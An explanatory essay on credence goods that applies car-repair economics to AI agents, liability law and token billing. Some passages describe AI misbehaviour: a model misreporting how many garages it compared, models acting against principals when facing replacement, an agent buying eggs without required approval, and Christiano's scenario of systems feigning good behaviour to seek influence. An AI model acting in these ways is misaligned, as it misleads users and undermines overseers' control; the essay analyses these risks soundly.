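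A guarantee can also encourage overtreatment when the mechanic is unsure what is wrong. Suppose he charges the equal-markup prices of $100 for a minor repair and $290 for a major one, which earn him $40 on either, and he is 90 per cent sure that the fault is minor. If he guarantees the minor repair, there is a 10 per cent chance that he must do the major one for free, which cuts his average profit to $15. He would earn more by doing the major repair at once, even though trying the minor one first would use an average of $85 in parts and labour, compared with $250 for the major repair.

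In *Diagnostic uncertainty and insurance coverage in credence goods markets. An experiment*, Balafoutas, Fornwagner and colleagues (2023) tested this problem in a laboratory with 576 participants. Sellers paid a penalty if they gave the cheap service to a customer with a serious problem, and in some versions their diagnosis was right only 70 per cent of the time. The model predicts that when both services have the same markup, most of these sellers will give everyone the expensive one. As expected, less reliable diagnosis led to less efficient service, and customers became less willing to buy.

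Unlike a garage's own guarantee, insurance makes a third party pay for the repair. *Credence goods in the literature* (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020) describes a field experiment in which computer repair shops charged about €70 on average, but over 80 per cent more when the customer said that an insurer would pay. An insured owner would be wise to get a quote before mentioning her cover. Insurance may still do some good overall. In the experiment by Balafoutas and colleagues, insured customers received worse service but bought it more often, and the second effect was larger.

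### Testing guarantees against proof of the repair

Dulleck and Kerschbamer's model predicts that liability and verifiability work equally well. Dulleck and colleagues tested this with 936 students in 16 versions of a market, one for each combination of four features: liability, verifiability, customers' ability to recognise sellers they had met before, and a choice between competing sellers. Students played in groups of four sellers and four customers for 16 rounds.

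Half of the customers' problems were serious. A cure was worth 10 points to the customer. The cheap service cost the seller 2 points and the expensive one 6. Sellers posted a price for each service, and customers then decided whether to buy without knowing which service they needed. Anyone who did not trade received 1.6 points. Four points were worth €1.

With these numbers, the model predicts no trade if neither safeguard applies. The table gives the results when customers could neither recognise sellers nor choose between them. Efficiency is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players achieved. Each cheating rate is a share of the trades in which that kind of cheating could occur.

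| | Neither safeguard | Verifiability only | Liability only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers who bought | 45% | 50% | 82% | 82% |
| Efficiency | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Undertreatment | 53% | 60% | Impossible | Impossible |
| Overtreatment | 6% | 5% | 2% | 3% |
| Overcharging | 88% | Impossible | 75% | Impossible |
| Customer's average earnings, in points | 1.00 | 1.06 | 2.12 | 2.37 |

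Liability was therefore much more effective than verifiability. Without liability, customers would have earned more by never buying, but they were slow to learn this. After a seller undertreated them, 32 per cent still bought again in the next round, compared with 57 per cent of those whose problem the seller had solved.

Even with liability, sellers overcharged 75 per cent of the customers who could have paid the lower price, but this did little harm because the two prices were usually close together, most often 6 and 8 points. At the garage's prices of $100 and $400, an owner who relied on liability alone could lose much more. Customers also paid about 10 per cent more on average with liability than with neither safeguard.

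With neither liability nor verifiability, 27 per cent of sellers provided the right service in every round, and with verifiability alone, 16 per cent did. But sellers overcharged so often without either safeguard that some of the 27 per cent probably inflated their bills.

### Why proof of the repair did not help

Verifiability works only when both services have the same markup, which in this experiment meant prices 4 points apart. Sellers chose such prices only about 4 per cent of the time. In about 95 per cent of cases the gap was smaller, which made the cheap service more profitable and gave sellers a reason to undertreat. At prices of 6 and 8, for example, a seller earned 4 points from the cheap service and only 2 from the expensive one. These prices may have appealed to sellers because an honest seller and the customer would each gain 3 points on average.

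Equal markups did not guarantee honest service either. Sellers who chose them still overtreated about 40 per cent of customers with minor problems, although this figure rests on few cases. At prices of 4 and 8, the seller earns 2 points from either service, while a customer with a minor problem gains 6 points from the cheap one and 2 from the expensive one. A seller who resents earning less than the customer can make their earnings equal by providing the expensive service, without earning any less himself. Likewise, a mechanic who earns $40 on every repair can cost an owner he dislikes $190 without losing any money.

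In a follow-up study that Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe, fewer than a quarter of sellers behaved with the pure self-interest that theory usually assumes. Some were generous, and others were envious or spiteful. This could explain why verifiability made so little difference. Theory predicts the worst outcome with neither safeguard and the best with verifiability, so generous sellers can only improve the first and spiteful sellers can only worsen the second. Liability is less sensitive to sellers' attitudes because it stops them from leaving a serious problem unsolved. Hidden costs may undermine equal markups in real garages, but they cannot explain verifiability's weak effect here because everyone in the laboratory knew the sellers' costs.

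Dulleck and colleagues concluded that asking a mechanic to put the old parts in the trunk cannot be an effective remedy, although two of them had suggested it in 2006. The request may still help an owner who also has a guarantee. The guarantee discourages the mechanic from doing too little, and the old part makes it harder for him to charge $400 for a minor fix.

### Changing how the owner pays

A flat price needs a guarantee because it rewards a mechanic for doing less. If he charges $195 for curing the noise, he saves $190 by doing the minor fix on a car that needs the major repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer report similar behaviour in laboratory experiments with medical students. Those paid a fee for each service tended to provide too much, and those paid a fixed sum per patient provided too little.

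The owner could instead pay the second mechanic $100 for a diagnosis and take the car to the first only for the repair. Balafoutas and Kerschbamer describe an experiment on separate diagnosis in which prices fell and overtreatment dropped by 26 per cent. But undertreatment rose by 19 per cent, and efficiency rose by only 5 per cent overall, a gain that could have been due to chance.

The two mechanics might also collude. If the second one confirms an unnecessary major repair, the first earns an extra $110, so he could offer the second mechanic more than the $100 fee for an honest inspection and still profit.

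Separating diagnosis from repair does not guarantee a careful diagnosis, since a mechanic who collects $100 whatever he finds can guess. Helmut Bester and Matthias Dahm proposed paying him less if the cheap repair he recommends fails. For example, the owner could pay the mechanic and the repairer $100 each if the repair works, or pay the mechanic $60 and the repairer $140 if it fails. She pays $200 in total either way, so she gains nothing by falsely reporting a failure. However, a repairer who earns more after a failure might be tempted to do the job badly.

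### Repeat business

A garage that wants repeat business has a reason to please its customers, but pleasing them is not always the same as being honest. Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, studied this incentive in California, where private garages inspected cars' emissions and could also repair the cars that failed. His data covered 7,519 cars inspected in 1992 at 29 garages in Fresno, and he traced many of them to their previous inspection two years earlier.

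Private inspectors failed about 20 per cent of cars, even though garages could have sold more repairs by failing clean ones. State officials would have failed about 40 per cent of similar cars. Hubbard estimated that a customer whose car passed had a 70 per cent chance of choosing the same garage next time, compared with 54 per cent if it failed. He also estimated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a garage an average of about $98 a month in inspection revenue.

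These customers mostly rewarded leniency. They needed a certificate to register their cars and gained little from cleaner exhaust, so a garage that honestly failed a dirty car risked losing the customer. But dealers inspecting newer cars of their own make failed about as many as state officials would have. A warranty covered emission repairs on those cars, so a failure cost the owner much less.

A car owner with a noisy engine would similarly reward a garage for a small bill. That may discourage overtreatment and overcharging, but it also favours a mechanic who patches up a serious fault cheaply, at least until the noise returns. She also reacts only to what she can see, and an unnecessary repair is much harder to notice than a failed emissions inspection. This may be why Schneider found no significant benefit from the prospect of repeat business.

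Losing one customer may also be too small a threat to deter the mechanic. Suppose a doubtful $400 bill made the owner 16 percentage points less likely to return, as a failed inspection did in Fresno. The mechanic would give up the $110 he gains from overtreatment only if he expected at least $690 in future profit from her, which is the profit from more than four major repairs.

In the experiment by Dulleck and colleagues, letting customers recognise sellers made customers more trusting but no better off. In markets with neither liability nor verifiability, it raised the share who bought from 45 to 63 per cent and reduced overcharging from 88 to 62 per cent. But sellers still undertreated 56 per cent of customers with serious problems, and customers earned an average of 0.75 points, less than half of what they would have received by not buying.

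### Competition

More competition makes it easier for an owner to go elsewhere. In the laboratory, when customers could choose between four sellers, prices fell by about 2 points and more customers bought, but sellers did not become more honest overall. With neither safeguard, sellers undertreated 73 per cent of customers with serious problems. With liability, competition pushed prices so low that sellers would have earned more by not trading.

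Evidence from German garages is more encouraging but very limited. Rasch and Waibel (2015), in *What Drives Fraud in a Credence Goods Market?*, used tests in which ADAC, the country's main automobile club, planted five simple faults in cars due for a routine inspection. Of 134 garages, six charged for more repairs than they had done. Allowing for other differences, garages with more than the median number of competitors within ten kilometres were 7.8 percentage points less likely to overcharge. But with only six offenders, one or two more cases could change the result.

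Garages close to a motorway were 7.7 percentage points more likely to overcharge, perhaps because they serve more stranded drivers they will never see again. This result disappeared when Rasch and Waibel added 25 garages from a single chain and left out the garages' finances, which they could not compare within the chain. In the main sample, garages whose debts exceeded their assets were 11.4 percentage points more likely to overcharge, perhaps because a court could take little from them.

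Garages that found fewer of the planted faults also overcharged more often. Rasch and Waibel suggest that competent garages have lower costs and so gain more from honest work. Alternatively, careless garages may also make mistakes on their bills, which the tests could not distinguish from fraud.

Competition can increase dishonesty when the customer benefits from it. Rasch and Waibel cite a study of emissions testing in which fraud increased with competition, because drivers preferred garages that passed more cars.

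### Online ratings

Online ratings can help an owner choose a garage if those that treat customers well in visible ways also tend to be honest. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter (2023), in *Credence goods markets, online information and repair prices*, tested this by taking laptops with loosened memory modules to 58 computer repair shops in Berlin. The correct repair was to push the modules back into place.

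Every shop fixed the laptop, but shops in the better-rated half charged €43 on average, while those in the worse-rated half charged €60. The difference was barely statistically significant, and some shops may have charged more because their costs were higher, not because they cheated. Star ratings depended heavily on whether staff were friendly and whether the repair had worked, both of which customers can judge.

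Favourable reviews can also mislead. The review site Yelp uses software to separate the reviews it recommends from those it considers less reliable. Shops with more favourable recommended reviews charged less, while shops with more favourable unrecommended reviews charged more. Of the unrecommended reviews, 76 per cent gave five stars, compared with 54 per cent of the recommended ones. Some shops may have written or commissioned their own reviews, so an owner should give little weight to praise that a site has filtered out.

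### What to tell the garage

Mentioning a second opinion to keep a mechanic honest can have the opposite effect. Bindra, Kerschbamer and colleagues (2020) found this in *Reveal it or conceal it*, for which they took desktop computers with two destroyed memory modules to 103 repair shops in four German cities. Some customers simply asked for a repair, while others said that another shop had already diagnosed a hardware problem or had called the computer irreparable.

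About three-quarters of shops repaired the computer whether or not the customer mentioned another diagnosis, but mentioning one raised the average price of a successful repair from €189 to €228. Kerschbamer and colleagues suggest that a shop may expect a customer who has already visited another shop to accept whatever it recommends, because looking for a third would be too much trouble.

Second opinions were more useful when customers kept them private. Bindra and colleagues used the results to simulate the average cost of three strategies, including diagnosis fees and the €750 price of a replacement if a shop wrongly recommended one. The average was €277 for customers who used one shop and €347 for those who used one shop and mentioned another's diagnosis. It was €223 for those who got two private opinions and chose the cheaper offer, about 20 per cent less than using one shop. The simulation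 leaves out the time spent visiting shops.

Most of the saving came from avoiding an unnecessary new computer. Choosing the lower of two repair prices saved only about €27, less than the €38 cost of another diagnosis. A second opinion is therefore most valuable when a wrong recommendation would be very expensive. For the car owner, checking a $400 quotation is worthwhile only if the chance of a mistake is at least one in three. If the garage quoted $3,000 for a new engine, and the alternative was a $400 repair, a 4 per cent chance would be enough.

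Keeping the first diagnosis private also makes the second opinion better evidence. Two mechanics who are guessing will seldom name the same fault, so agreement suggests that both examined the car properly. But a second mechanic who knows the first diagnosis can agree with it without looking at the car.

A customer also takes a risk if she guesses at the fault herself. Kerschbamer and colleagues had customers take laptops with loose memory modules to 119 shops in five German cities, after sending each shop one of five messages.

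| What the customer told the shop | Average bill |
|---|---|
| No guess and no price limit | €38 |
| A correct guess that the memory was the problem | €45 |
| A wrong guess that the main board was the problem | €67, leaving out one bill of €450 |
| To ask before charging more than €50 | €47 |
| To ask before charging more than €200 | €87 |

The wrong guess and the €200 limit raised bills substantially, while the correct guess and the €50 limit made no statistically significant difference. Shops also claimed unrelated repairs on 22 per cent of the laptops brought in with the wrong guess or the €200 limit, compared with 7 per cent of the others. Extra diagnostic work is unlikely to explain this, because 26 of 30 shops later said a wrong guess would probably not lengthen the job.

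An owner who knows only that the engine makes a noise should describe the noise and keep her theories and her budget to herself.

### Matching the remedy to the cheating

An owner who does not know which kind of cheating to expect could look for a garage that offers a flat price with a guarantee. The combination discourages all three kinds of cheating, provided most owners would claim on the guarantee. But few garages may offer this for an unexplained noise, and $195 is poor value for an owner who is fairly sure the fault is minor.

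If she has to accept separate prices for each repair, the best remedy depends on what worries her most.

| The owner's main worry | What to try | When it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| The mechanic will do too little | A written guarantee, preferably with a full refund | The fault returns after the guarantee ends, or the garage goes bankrupt |
| The mechanic will do unnecessary work | A private second opinion before she approves the repair | The inspection costs more than it is likely to save, or the mechanics collude |
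| The mechanic will bill for work he has not done | A request for the old parts when she places the order, as well as a guarantee | The repair leaves no old part, or he substitutes one from another car |
| The mechanic will honestly misread the fault | A private second opinion on expensive repairs | Both mechanics make the same mistake |
| The mechanic will work carelessly, and the fault will appear much later | An inspection of the finished work | The inspector cannot see the defect without taking the engine apart |
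| The garage will charge too much for a job she can name | Quotations from several garages | She has named the wrong job |

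## Deciding who the agent is, and who can be made to pay, when the work goes to an AI system

A car owner can now find a garage by using an AI agent, an AI system that carries out a task over many steps with little supervision. The AI provider is the company that trains or serves the model and charges for its use. The agent and the provider have different things to gain from a bad booking, and only the provider has money the owner could recover, though she may think of the two as one.

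Suppose her car needs the major repair and she tells the AI agent to spend no more than $450. Two equally good garages offer the repair, one for $400 and the other for $350, and the AI agent books the more expensive one. She pays less than her limit and never hears about the cheaper offer.

One possible reason is that the $400 garage pays the AI provider a 10 per cent commission. The provider then gains $40 and she loses $50. Riedl and Desai (2025), in *AI Agents and the Law*, call this the "agentic loyalty problem". They note that companies routinely give a model instructions that the user does not see, and that OpenAI's published rules of February 2025 ranked such instructions above the user's. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) mentions a shopping service that takes a 20 per cent commission. A provider that sells its recommendations has much the same motive as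 a garage that sells unnecessary repairs, and a court can fine it in the same way.

The AI agent could also make the same booking without any commission if its training had left it with a preference for garages that recycle their oil. Riedl and Desai imagine a similar case, in which an agent pays more to a seller committed to ending animal cruelty. The owner still loses $50, but the provider gains nothing and may not know about the preference.

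The provider also has a principal–agent problem, because it delegates work to a model whose behaviour it cannot fully predict. Suppose the model compares two garages and reports that it compared ten. The provider can record every step the model takes, which few car owners can do with a mechanic. But the provider handles too many tasks for its staff to read every record, and a record may not show why the model lied.

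| Relationship | Who gains from misbehaviour | Who can observe it | Who has something to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and AI provider | The provider, through commissions or lower running costs | The provider knows its own instructions and deals, while the user sees mainly the result | The provider can lose revenue, its reputation and lawsuits |
| User and AI agent | Possibly nobody, if the behaviour is a by-product of training | The user sees the result and whatever record she can get | The user loses money, but the AI agent has none to lose |
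| AI provider and its own model | Possibly nobody | The provider can record the model's actions but may not understand them | The provider can lose customers and may have to pay for harm |

### Whether a model has anything to gain

An AI agent is an agent in the same broad sense as the mechanic. But the economics of fines and inspections also assumes an agent who, like the mechanic, wants money and compares what he would gain by cheating with what he might lose. It is less clear that a model wants anything its principal could take away.

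*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) argues that the economic principal-agent framework applies to systems in which a supervising AI agent divides a task among other agents and combines their answers. Each agent can take in only a limited amount of text at a time, so one that has read a long document knows things its supervisor does not. The supervisor also cannot predict what a model will do from its internal numbers. When an agent explains a decision, it may be constructing the explanation afterwards instead of revealing the reasoning it used.

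None of this matters much if the agents share the supervisor's goals. Rauba and colleagues therefore also cite evidence of conflicting goals, including simulations in which models from several developers misbehaved when they faced replacement. Researchers designed those simulations to create a conflict, so the results show that models can act against their principals, but not how often they would do so when booking a car repair.

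Rauba and colleagues explain incentives with the example of a miner whose employer cannot see how hard he works. Hard work raises the miner's chance of finding gold from one in three to two in three. A find is worth $2,000 and a failure $500. On a fixed wage, he has no reason to make the effort. A $100 bonus for finding gold gives him one, and raises the employer's average profit from $1,000 to about $1,433. The bonus works because the miner wants the money. A model has no wages, savings or career, so the same offer may have no effect on it, and this is where the comparison with people is weakest.

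Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, nevertheless recommend treating an AI agent as if it maximised the user's payment minus the cost of the work. They admit that this partly conflates AI agents with their providers, which are usually profit-seeking companies, and that it is less clear how models respond to incentives. They suggest that a model may pick up its provider's aims during training.

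Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's preliminary evidence comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which became worse at complex engineering tasks after two design changes. One let the model decide how long to think, and the other set its default effort to a middle level. They interpret the decline as an agent saving effort. But Anthropic chose both settings and received the savings, so the episode is better evidence that providers have an incentive to limit their models' work than that the models have one themselves.

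Desai and Riedl object more strongly to treating software like a person. They think it is probably a mistake to see the low scores that developers give a model in training as punishment, because software does not fear a penalty as a person fears a fine or prison. A low score may change what the model does next time, but it does not give the owner back her $50.

A model might still have a use for something other than money, such as computing power. An economist could replace wages with computing time in the usual equations and ask how much of it an AI agent would divert to its own purposes. That makes sense for a system that runs for months and can store what it gains, but less so for one that the provider switches off as soon as it has booked the repair.

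So the owner should expect an AI agent, like a mechanic, to have information she lacks and goals that sometimes conflict with hers. But she should not assume that a penalty that would deter the mechanic would also deter the AI agent.

### Hanson and Christiano on how much principals could lose

Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer training AI systems from human feedback, thinks people could lose far more to AI agents than car owners lose to mechanics. *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes two ways this could happen.

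The first begins with goals that are easy to measure. Machine learning can try huge numbers of strategies and keep whichever scores best, so it is better at reducing reported crimes than at preventing crime, and better at persuading people than at helping them find out what is true. If a garage tells an AI system to reduce complaints, the system might improve repairs for a while, but later it might hide the complaints form. Christiano expects that people will at first notice such problems and improve their measures. As the systems become more complicated, people would need other AI systems to make these corrections, and those would pursue simple measures too.

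In the second, training produces some systems that seek influence for its own sake. Such a system would do well in training because good work is a way to gain more responsibility. Testers who reward systems for seeming well behaved would also reward those that are pretending. Christiano fears that many of these systems could stop cooperating at about the same time, perhaps during a war or a natural disaster, when people could no longer recover control.

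The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on his blog Overcoming Bias, that this does not fit what economists know about agency. An agent can earn agency rents, the extra income he gets because the principal cannot see everything he knows and does, such as the mechanic's additional $110 from an unnecessary major repair. Hanson thinks it plausible that losses to these rents grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work. If AI agents do twice as much for people, people might lose twice as much to them and still be better off.

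Economists have identified many things that make agency problems worse, such as noisier results, more impatient principals and agents who can easily coordinate, but according to Hanson, greater intelligence is not among them. Most models already assume that agents reason perfectly, and the losses in those models are usually modest. He gives the example of a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs help managing a fortune. It is far from obvious that cleverer advisers would leave the child worse off, so Hanson puts the burden of argument on those who think AI is different.

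A comment under Hanson's post offers some early experimental evidence. In 2023, Phelps and Ranson gave two older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a simple online shopping task and found that both overrode their principal's objectives. This supports the claim that AI agents can have goals that conflict with their principal's, but a bad purchase is the sort of limited loss that Hanson expects.

Hanson's argument is strongest against the idea that AI agents will take an ever larger share of the value of each task, but Christiano's argument does not depend on that idea. He writes that the early stages may look much like ordinary corporate lobbying or agency problems, and that people really will be getting richer for a while. Suppose the young king's adviser skims 2 per cent of the fortune every year, which an economist would count as agency rent. If the adviser saves that money and later pays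 the palace guard to depose the king, the king loses everything. Few models of agency include what an agent does with his money after the job.

History might help settle whether the gap in ability makes such betrayals more likely. The useful comparison is whether advisers deposed child rulers more often than adult rulers, because examples of deposed children alone would not be enough when adults were deposed too.

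Several assumptions in the economic models also become doubtful when the agent is far more capable than the principal:

- The principal knows every action the agent could take. A car owner can list the ways a mechanic might cheat her, but she may not foresee what an AI agent would do. OpenAI researchers imagined one that was told to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake and bought a ticket to Japan.
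- The principal reasons at least as well as the agent. Economists have written very few models in which she reasons worse, because they more often study companies that know more than their employees or customers about the contract.
- A court can enforce the contract. This is reasonable while AI systems are about as capable as people, but not if they could defy the court.
- The agent works for pay. Replacing pay with computing power might repair this assumption, at least for some systems.

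Hanson's supporters can answer that ordinary principals are often unaware of what their agents might do, and that economists would have noticed if their models missed most real agency problems. People would also presumably stop using AI agents whose agreements nobody could enforce, provided they found out in time. But an economist has to decide whether a dangerous action exists before writing down a model, so the model can't show whether one does. Results in this field are also sensitive to small changes in assumptions, so modest losses in one model are weak evidence about a very different agent.

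The economics of agency therefore gives little support to either side of the debate about catastrophe, but it may be more useful for estimating ordinary losses. Competition between AI agents could keep those losses small because providers can copy a model cheaply, while harder tasks and weaker monitoring would increase them.

### How a company answers for its agents

A court can order someone to pay for what a model did without deciding whether the model has interests. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) explains that a human employee who harms someone can be liable, and that the employer can be liable too, under what lawyers call vicarious liability, if the employee was acting within the boundaries of the job.

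Contracts follow similar rules. Suppose a garage tells an employee to spend at most $250 on parts and he spends $300. Riedl and Desai explain that an agent who exceeds his authority must cover the difference, so he owes the garage $50. But the garage may still have to pay the supplier in full if it gave him apparent authority, such as a title and a business card that made him look entitled to place the order, because the supplier could rely on that. This encourages the garage to be careful about whom it sends.

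Suppose the garage uses an AI agent to order the parts. The supplier still wants $300, but the garage cannot collect $50 from software. It could try to collect from the AI provider, but Desai and Riedl expect providers' terms of service to disclaim perfect operation, as software terms usually do. A disloyal human agent can also lose his pay, owe punitive damages or face criminal charges, but none of these threats applies to the AI agent.

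Software has some offsetting advantages. A human employee can ignore a spending limit and hope nobody notices, whereas a payment system can block an AI agent's order that exceeds it. Desai and Riedl argue that passwords, card limits and refunds already prevent or reverse many of the mistakes that worry other lawyers. Even so, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to ask before any significant purchase once spent $31.43 on a dozen eggs without asking. The journalist testing it could have cancelled the order, because his card company notified him.

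These protections work best when the mistake is visible. They would not help the car owner who pays $400 instead of $350, because the payment is below her limit and she doesn't know there is anything to dispute. Riedl and Desai want developers to train AI agents to be loyal to the user, but the company earning the commission would lose money by doing so.

American law does not treat an AI agent as its owner's legal agent. Kolt quotes the standard statement of agency law, under which a computer program is "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent". He suggests that agency law might become more relevant as AI agents become more autonomous, but others he cites think it will then stop being useful because the systems will be too fast and too hard to understand.

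A company might try to avoid liability by blaming its software. Air Canada tried this after its chatbot promised a customer a lower fare than the airline's policy allowed. It told British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but the tribunal held the airline liable. Desai and Riedl warn that companies will make this argument more often if people talk about software as if it were an independent agent. If the argument succeeded, the customer would have a claim against the software, which has no money to pay it.

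### New rules on who pays

California has closed off one version of that defence. Under Assembly Bill 316, enacted in 2025, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue in their defence that the system caused it autonomously. They can still argue that the system did not cause the harm, or that they could not have foreseen it. The law therefore does not make a garage pay for everything its AI agent does, and a customer must still prove her case.

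Congress has not passed a comparable law. The most direct proposal is the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft published by Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. Jacobs's office had announced their outline in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the draft would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an AI agent booked repairs that nobody had asked for at a dozen garages, the garages might be able to claim from its developer. The customer who overpaid by $50 is the user, not a third party, so this part of the draft would probably not help her.

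Hashim and colleagues describe two other bills on advanced AI, the MONITOR Act and the FRONTIER Act, and note that none of the three would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's separate proposal, the CLAIM Act, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026).

Europe has a similar gap. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive but later withdrew it. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, discusses renewed calls for such rules with Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament. One difficulty is deciding how to divide responsibility among the companies that train a model, build a product from it and put it to use. Another is that AI agents can cause harm during testing, before anyone sells them.

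### When the business using the AI agent cannot pay

These rules deter a business only if it has something to lose. Many deployers, as lawyers call businesses that use AI systems, are small. Suppose a garage lets an AI agent approve finished brake repairs from photographs. If nobody reviews the agent's decisions, there is a 2 per cent chance each year that it approves a bad repair that leads to an accident costing $30,000. Having a mechanic review them would cost $200 a year and cut the chance to 1 per cent.

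The review prevents an average of $300 of harm a year, so it is worth doing. But a garage with only $1,200 that a court could take would reduce its expected payments only from $24 to $12, so it would skip the review. A garage would need at least $20,000 to lose before the threat of a lawsuit made the review worthwhile.

Compulsory insurance can restore the garage's incentive to carry out the review. Excluding the insurer's own costs, the premium would be $600 a year without the review and $300 with it, so a garage that spends $200 on the review saves $300 on insurance. As with a mechanic's insurance, this works only if the insurer can check that the review takes place.

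Compulsory insurance would also lead some garages to stop using the AI agent. If the AI agent saves a garage only $400 a year, the garage should stop, because the review and the remaining accidents together cost $500.

AI agents may be easier to insure than mechanics because they can keep a detailed record of what they did, but they are harder to insure in that one fault can cause many accidents at once. Suppose 1,000 garages each pay $300 a year for insurance and have a 1 per cent chance of a $30,000 accident. If the accidents are unrelated, the insurer can expect about ten a year and pay for them out of the $300,000 it collects. But if all the garages use the same model, one faulty update could cause an accident at every garage in the same year, and the insurer would owe $30 million. Even if that happened only once a century, so that average claims were no higher, an insurer without large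 reserves would go bankrupt and leave the victims unpaid.

A large AI provider is more likely to be able to pay, and it can test an update before releasing it. Making the provider liable for faulty updates would give the right company a reason to take care. But if the provider had to pay for every accident, the garage would have no reason to spend $200 reviewing repairs. A court could make the provider pay for bad updates and the garage pay for skipped reviews if the records showed which had caused the accident.

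## Checking the bill from an AI provider

An AI provider can send a false bill much as a mechanic can. Suppose the garage pays an AI provider for a model that drafts its repair estimates. Providers usually charge a fixed price per token, a unit of text that may be a word, part of a word, a number or a symbol. The provider counts the tokens, and the garage sees the text and the total.

Much of the bill may be for text that the garage never sees. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. According to *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025), most major providers charge for this reasoning but show customers only a summary. In one example, a model used 2,624 tokens of hidden reasoning to produce an answer of a few hundred tokens. At an invented price of $10 per million tokens, that request would cost about 3 cents, almost nine-tenths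 of it for the reasoning. A million such requests would cost about $30,000.

All three kinds of cheating found in car repair are possible here, but researchers have found signs of only one in real services.

| In the garage | From an AI provider | Shown to be possible | Observed in the studies below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing for work not done | Reporting more tokens than the model produced | Yes, in simulations | No |
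| Doing unnecessary work | Adding reasoning that the question did not need | In principle | No |
| Doing the minor fix and billing for the major repair | Using a cheaper model than the one the customer paid for | Yes | Signs of it among unofficial resellers |

### Two tokens or four

A model can produce the same text from different tokens, so a provider can inflate the token count without changing the answer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, give the example of a model that names Damascus as the oldest city in the world. The model might write the name as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", but the provider could report "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus" and charge for four. The computing cost is the same, so the extra payment is a pure transfer from the user to the provider, like overcharging at the garage.

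Competition can make overstating token counts more tempting. A provider that cuts its price per token by 20 per cent and overstates its counts by 25 per cent earns as much per answer as an honest rival, and its lower advertised price attracts customers.

Customers could challenge some false counts if providers revealed how likely the model was to choose each token. Models often pick each token from a shortlist of the most likely ones, so a reported split of the text that uses any other token would be evidence of a false count. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest split that would pass this check is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case.

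A dishonest provider can overcharge without finding the longest split. In tests on answers to 600 prompts, a simple shortcut overstated one small model's count by up to 11.2 per cent when the shortlist covered 99 per cent of the probability, but by only 0.28 per cent when it covered 90 per cent. The provider still profited after paying to check that each split was believable. The shortcut worked at settings that make a model's choice of words more varied. People often use these settings for creative writing, so there might be less scope to overcharge for a garage's repair estimates.

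### Charging by the character

Artola Velasco and colleagues show that charging by the character removes the gain from misreporting how text was split into tokens. Their argument applies to any scheme that adds up a price for each token. To remove any gain from lying about the split, such a scheme must charge the same for every way of splitting the same text. Single characters are tokens too, so a provider can always report a word as separate letters. The price of a token must therefore equal the total price of its characters.

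Suppose tokens average four characters. A provider that charges $10 per million tokens could switch to $2.50 per million characters and earn about the same overall. "Damascus", which has eight letters, would then cost $0.00002 whether the provider reports two tokens or four.

The provider's costs still depend on the number of tokens, so it would earn more on some answers than on others. If a million tokens cost it $8 to produce, it would lose money on any answer that averages fewer than 3.2 characters per token. Such answers are more likely in languages other than English. In tests with one small model, a provider with an average margin of 20 per cent would still have made a profit on 92 per cent of answers. Providers would also have a new reason to develop models that fit more text into each token.

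Charging by the character works because customers can count the characters themselves, but they cannot do that with hidden reasoning. Charging this way also does not stop a provider from making its model long-winded, as Artola Velasco and colleagues acknowledge, or from using a cheaper model.

### Auditing the token count

An auditor can check for false token counts while providers continue to charge by the token. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a method in which a trusted auditor sends the provider prompts one at a time. For each answer, the auditor estimates the average number of tokens the model would use to write exactly that text, and subtracts this estimate from the number the provider reported. An honest provider's count will sometimes be above the estimate and sometimes below it, but the differences average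 zero.

The auditor combines these differences into a score, which starts at 1 and changes after each answer:

new score = old score × (1 + λ × E).

Here E is the number of extra tokens the provider reported, and λ controls how much one answer can move the score. The auditor must choose λ small enough that the score cannot become negative.

The score behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with $1 and keeps betting that the provider is dishonest. If the provider is honest, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 5 per cent. The auditor accuses the provider when the score passes 20, so the chance of accusing an honest provider is also at most 5 per cent, however many answers the auditor checks.

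Suppose λ is 0.07, the value the researchers used for one model, and the provider adds three tokens to every answer. If nothing else varied, each answer would multiply the score by 1.21, and the score would pass 20 at the sixteenth answer. If the provider added only one token, it would take 45 answers, so smaller frauds take longer to detect, though they also cost customers less.

In simulations with three small models, the audit caught dishonest providers after fewer than about 70 answers. The researchers also audited an honest provider of each model 150 times, checking up to 100 answers each time, with no false accusations. The audit can also use old bills, so a provider that stops cheating when it hears about the audit may still be caught.

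The audit needs the probabilities the model assigns to each token. Anyone can get these if the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). For other models, a regulator would probably have to require access. The simulations did not include a commercial provider.

### Reasoning the customer cannot see

Hidden reasoning is harder to audit because the customer has no text to compare with the billed token count. *CoIn* (2025) proposes using a trusted third-party auditor. The provider would commit to a record of the reasoning, which the auditor could check against the bill without showing it to the customer. The auditor would also test whether the reasoning was relevant to the answer.

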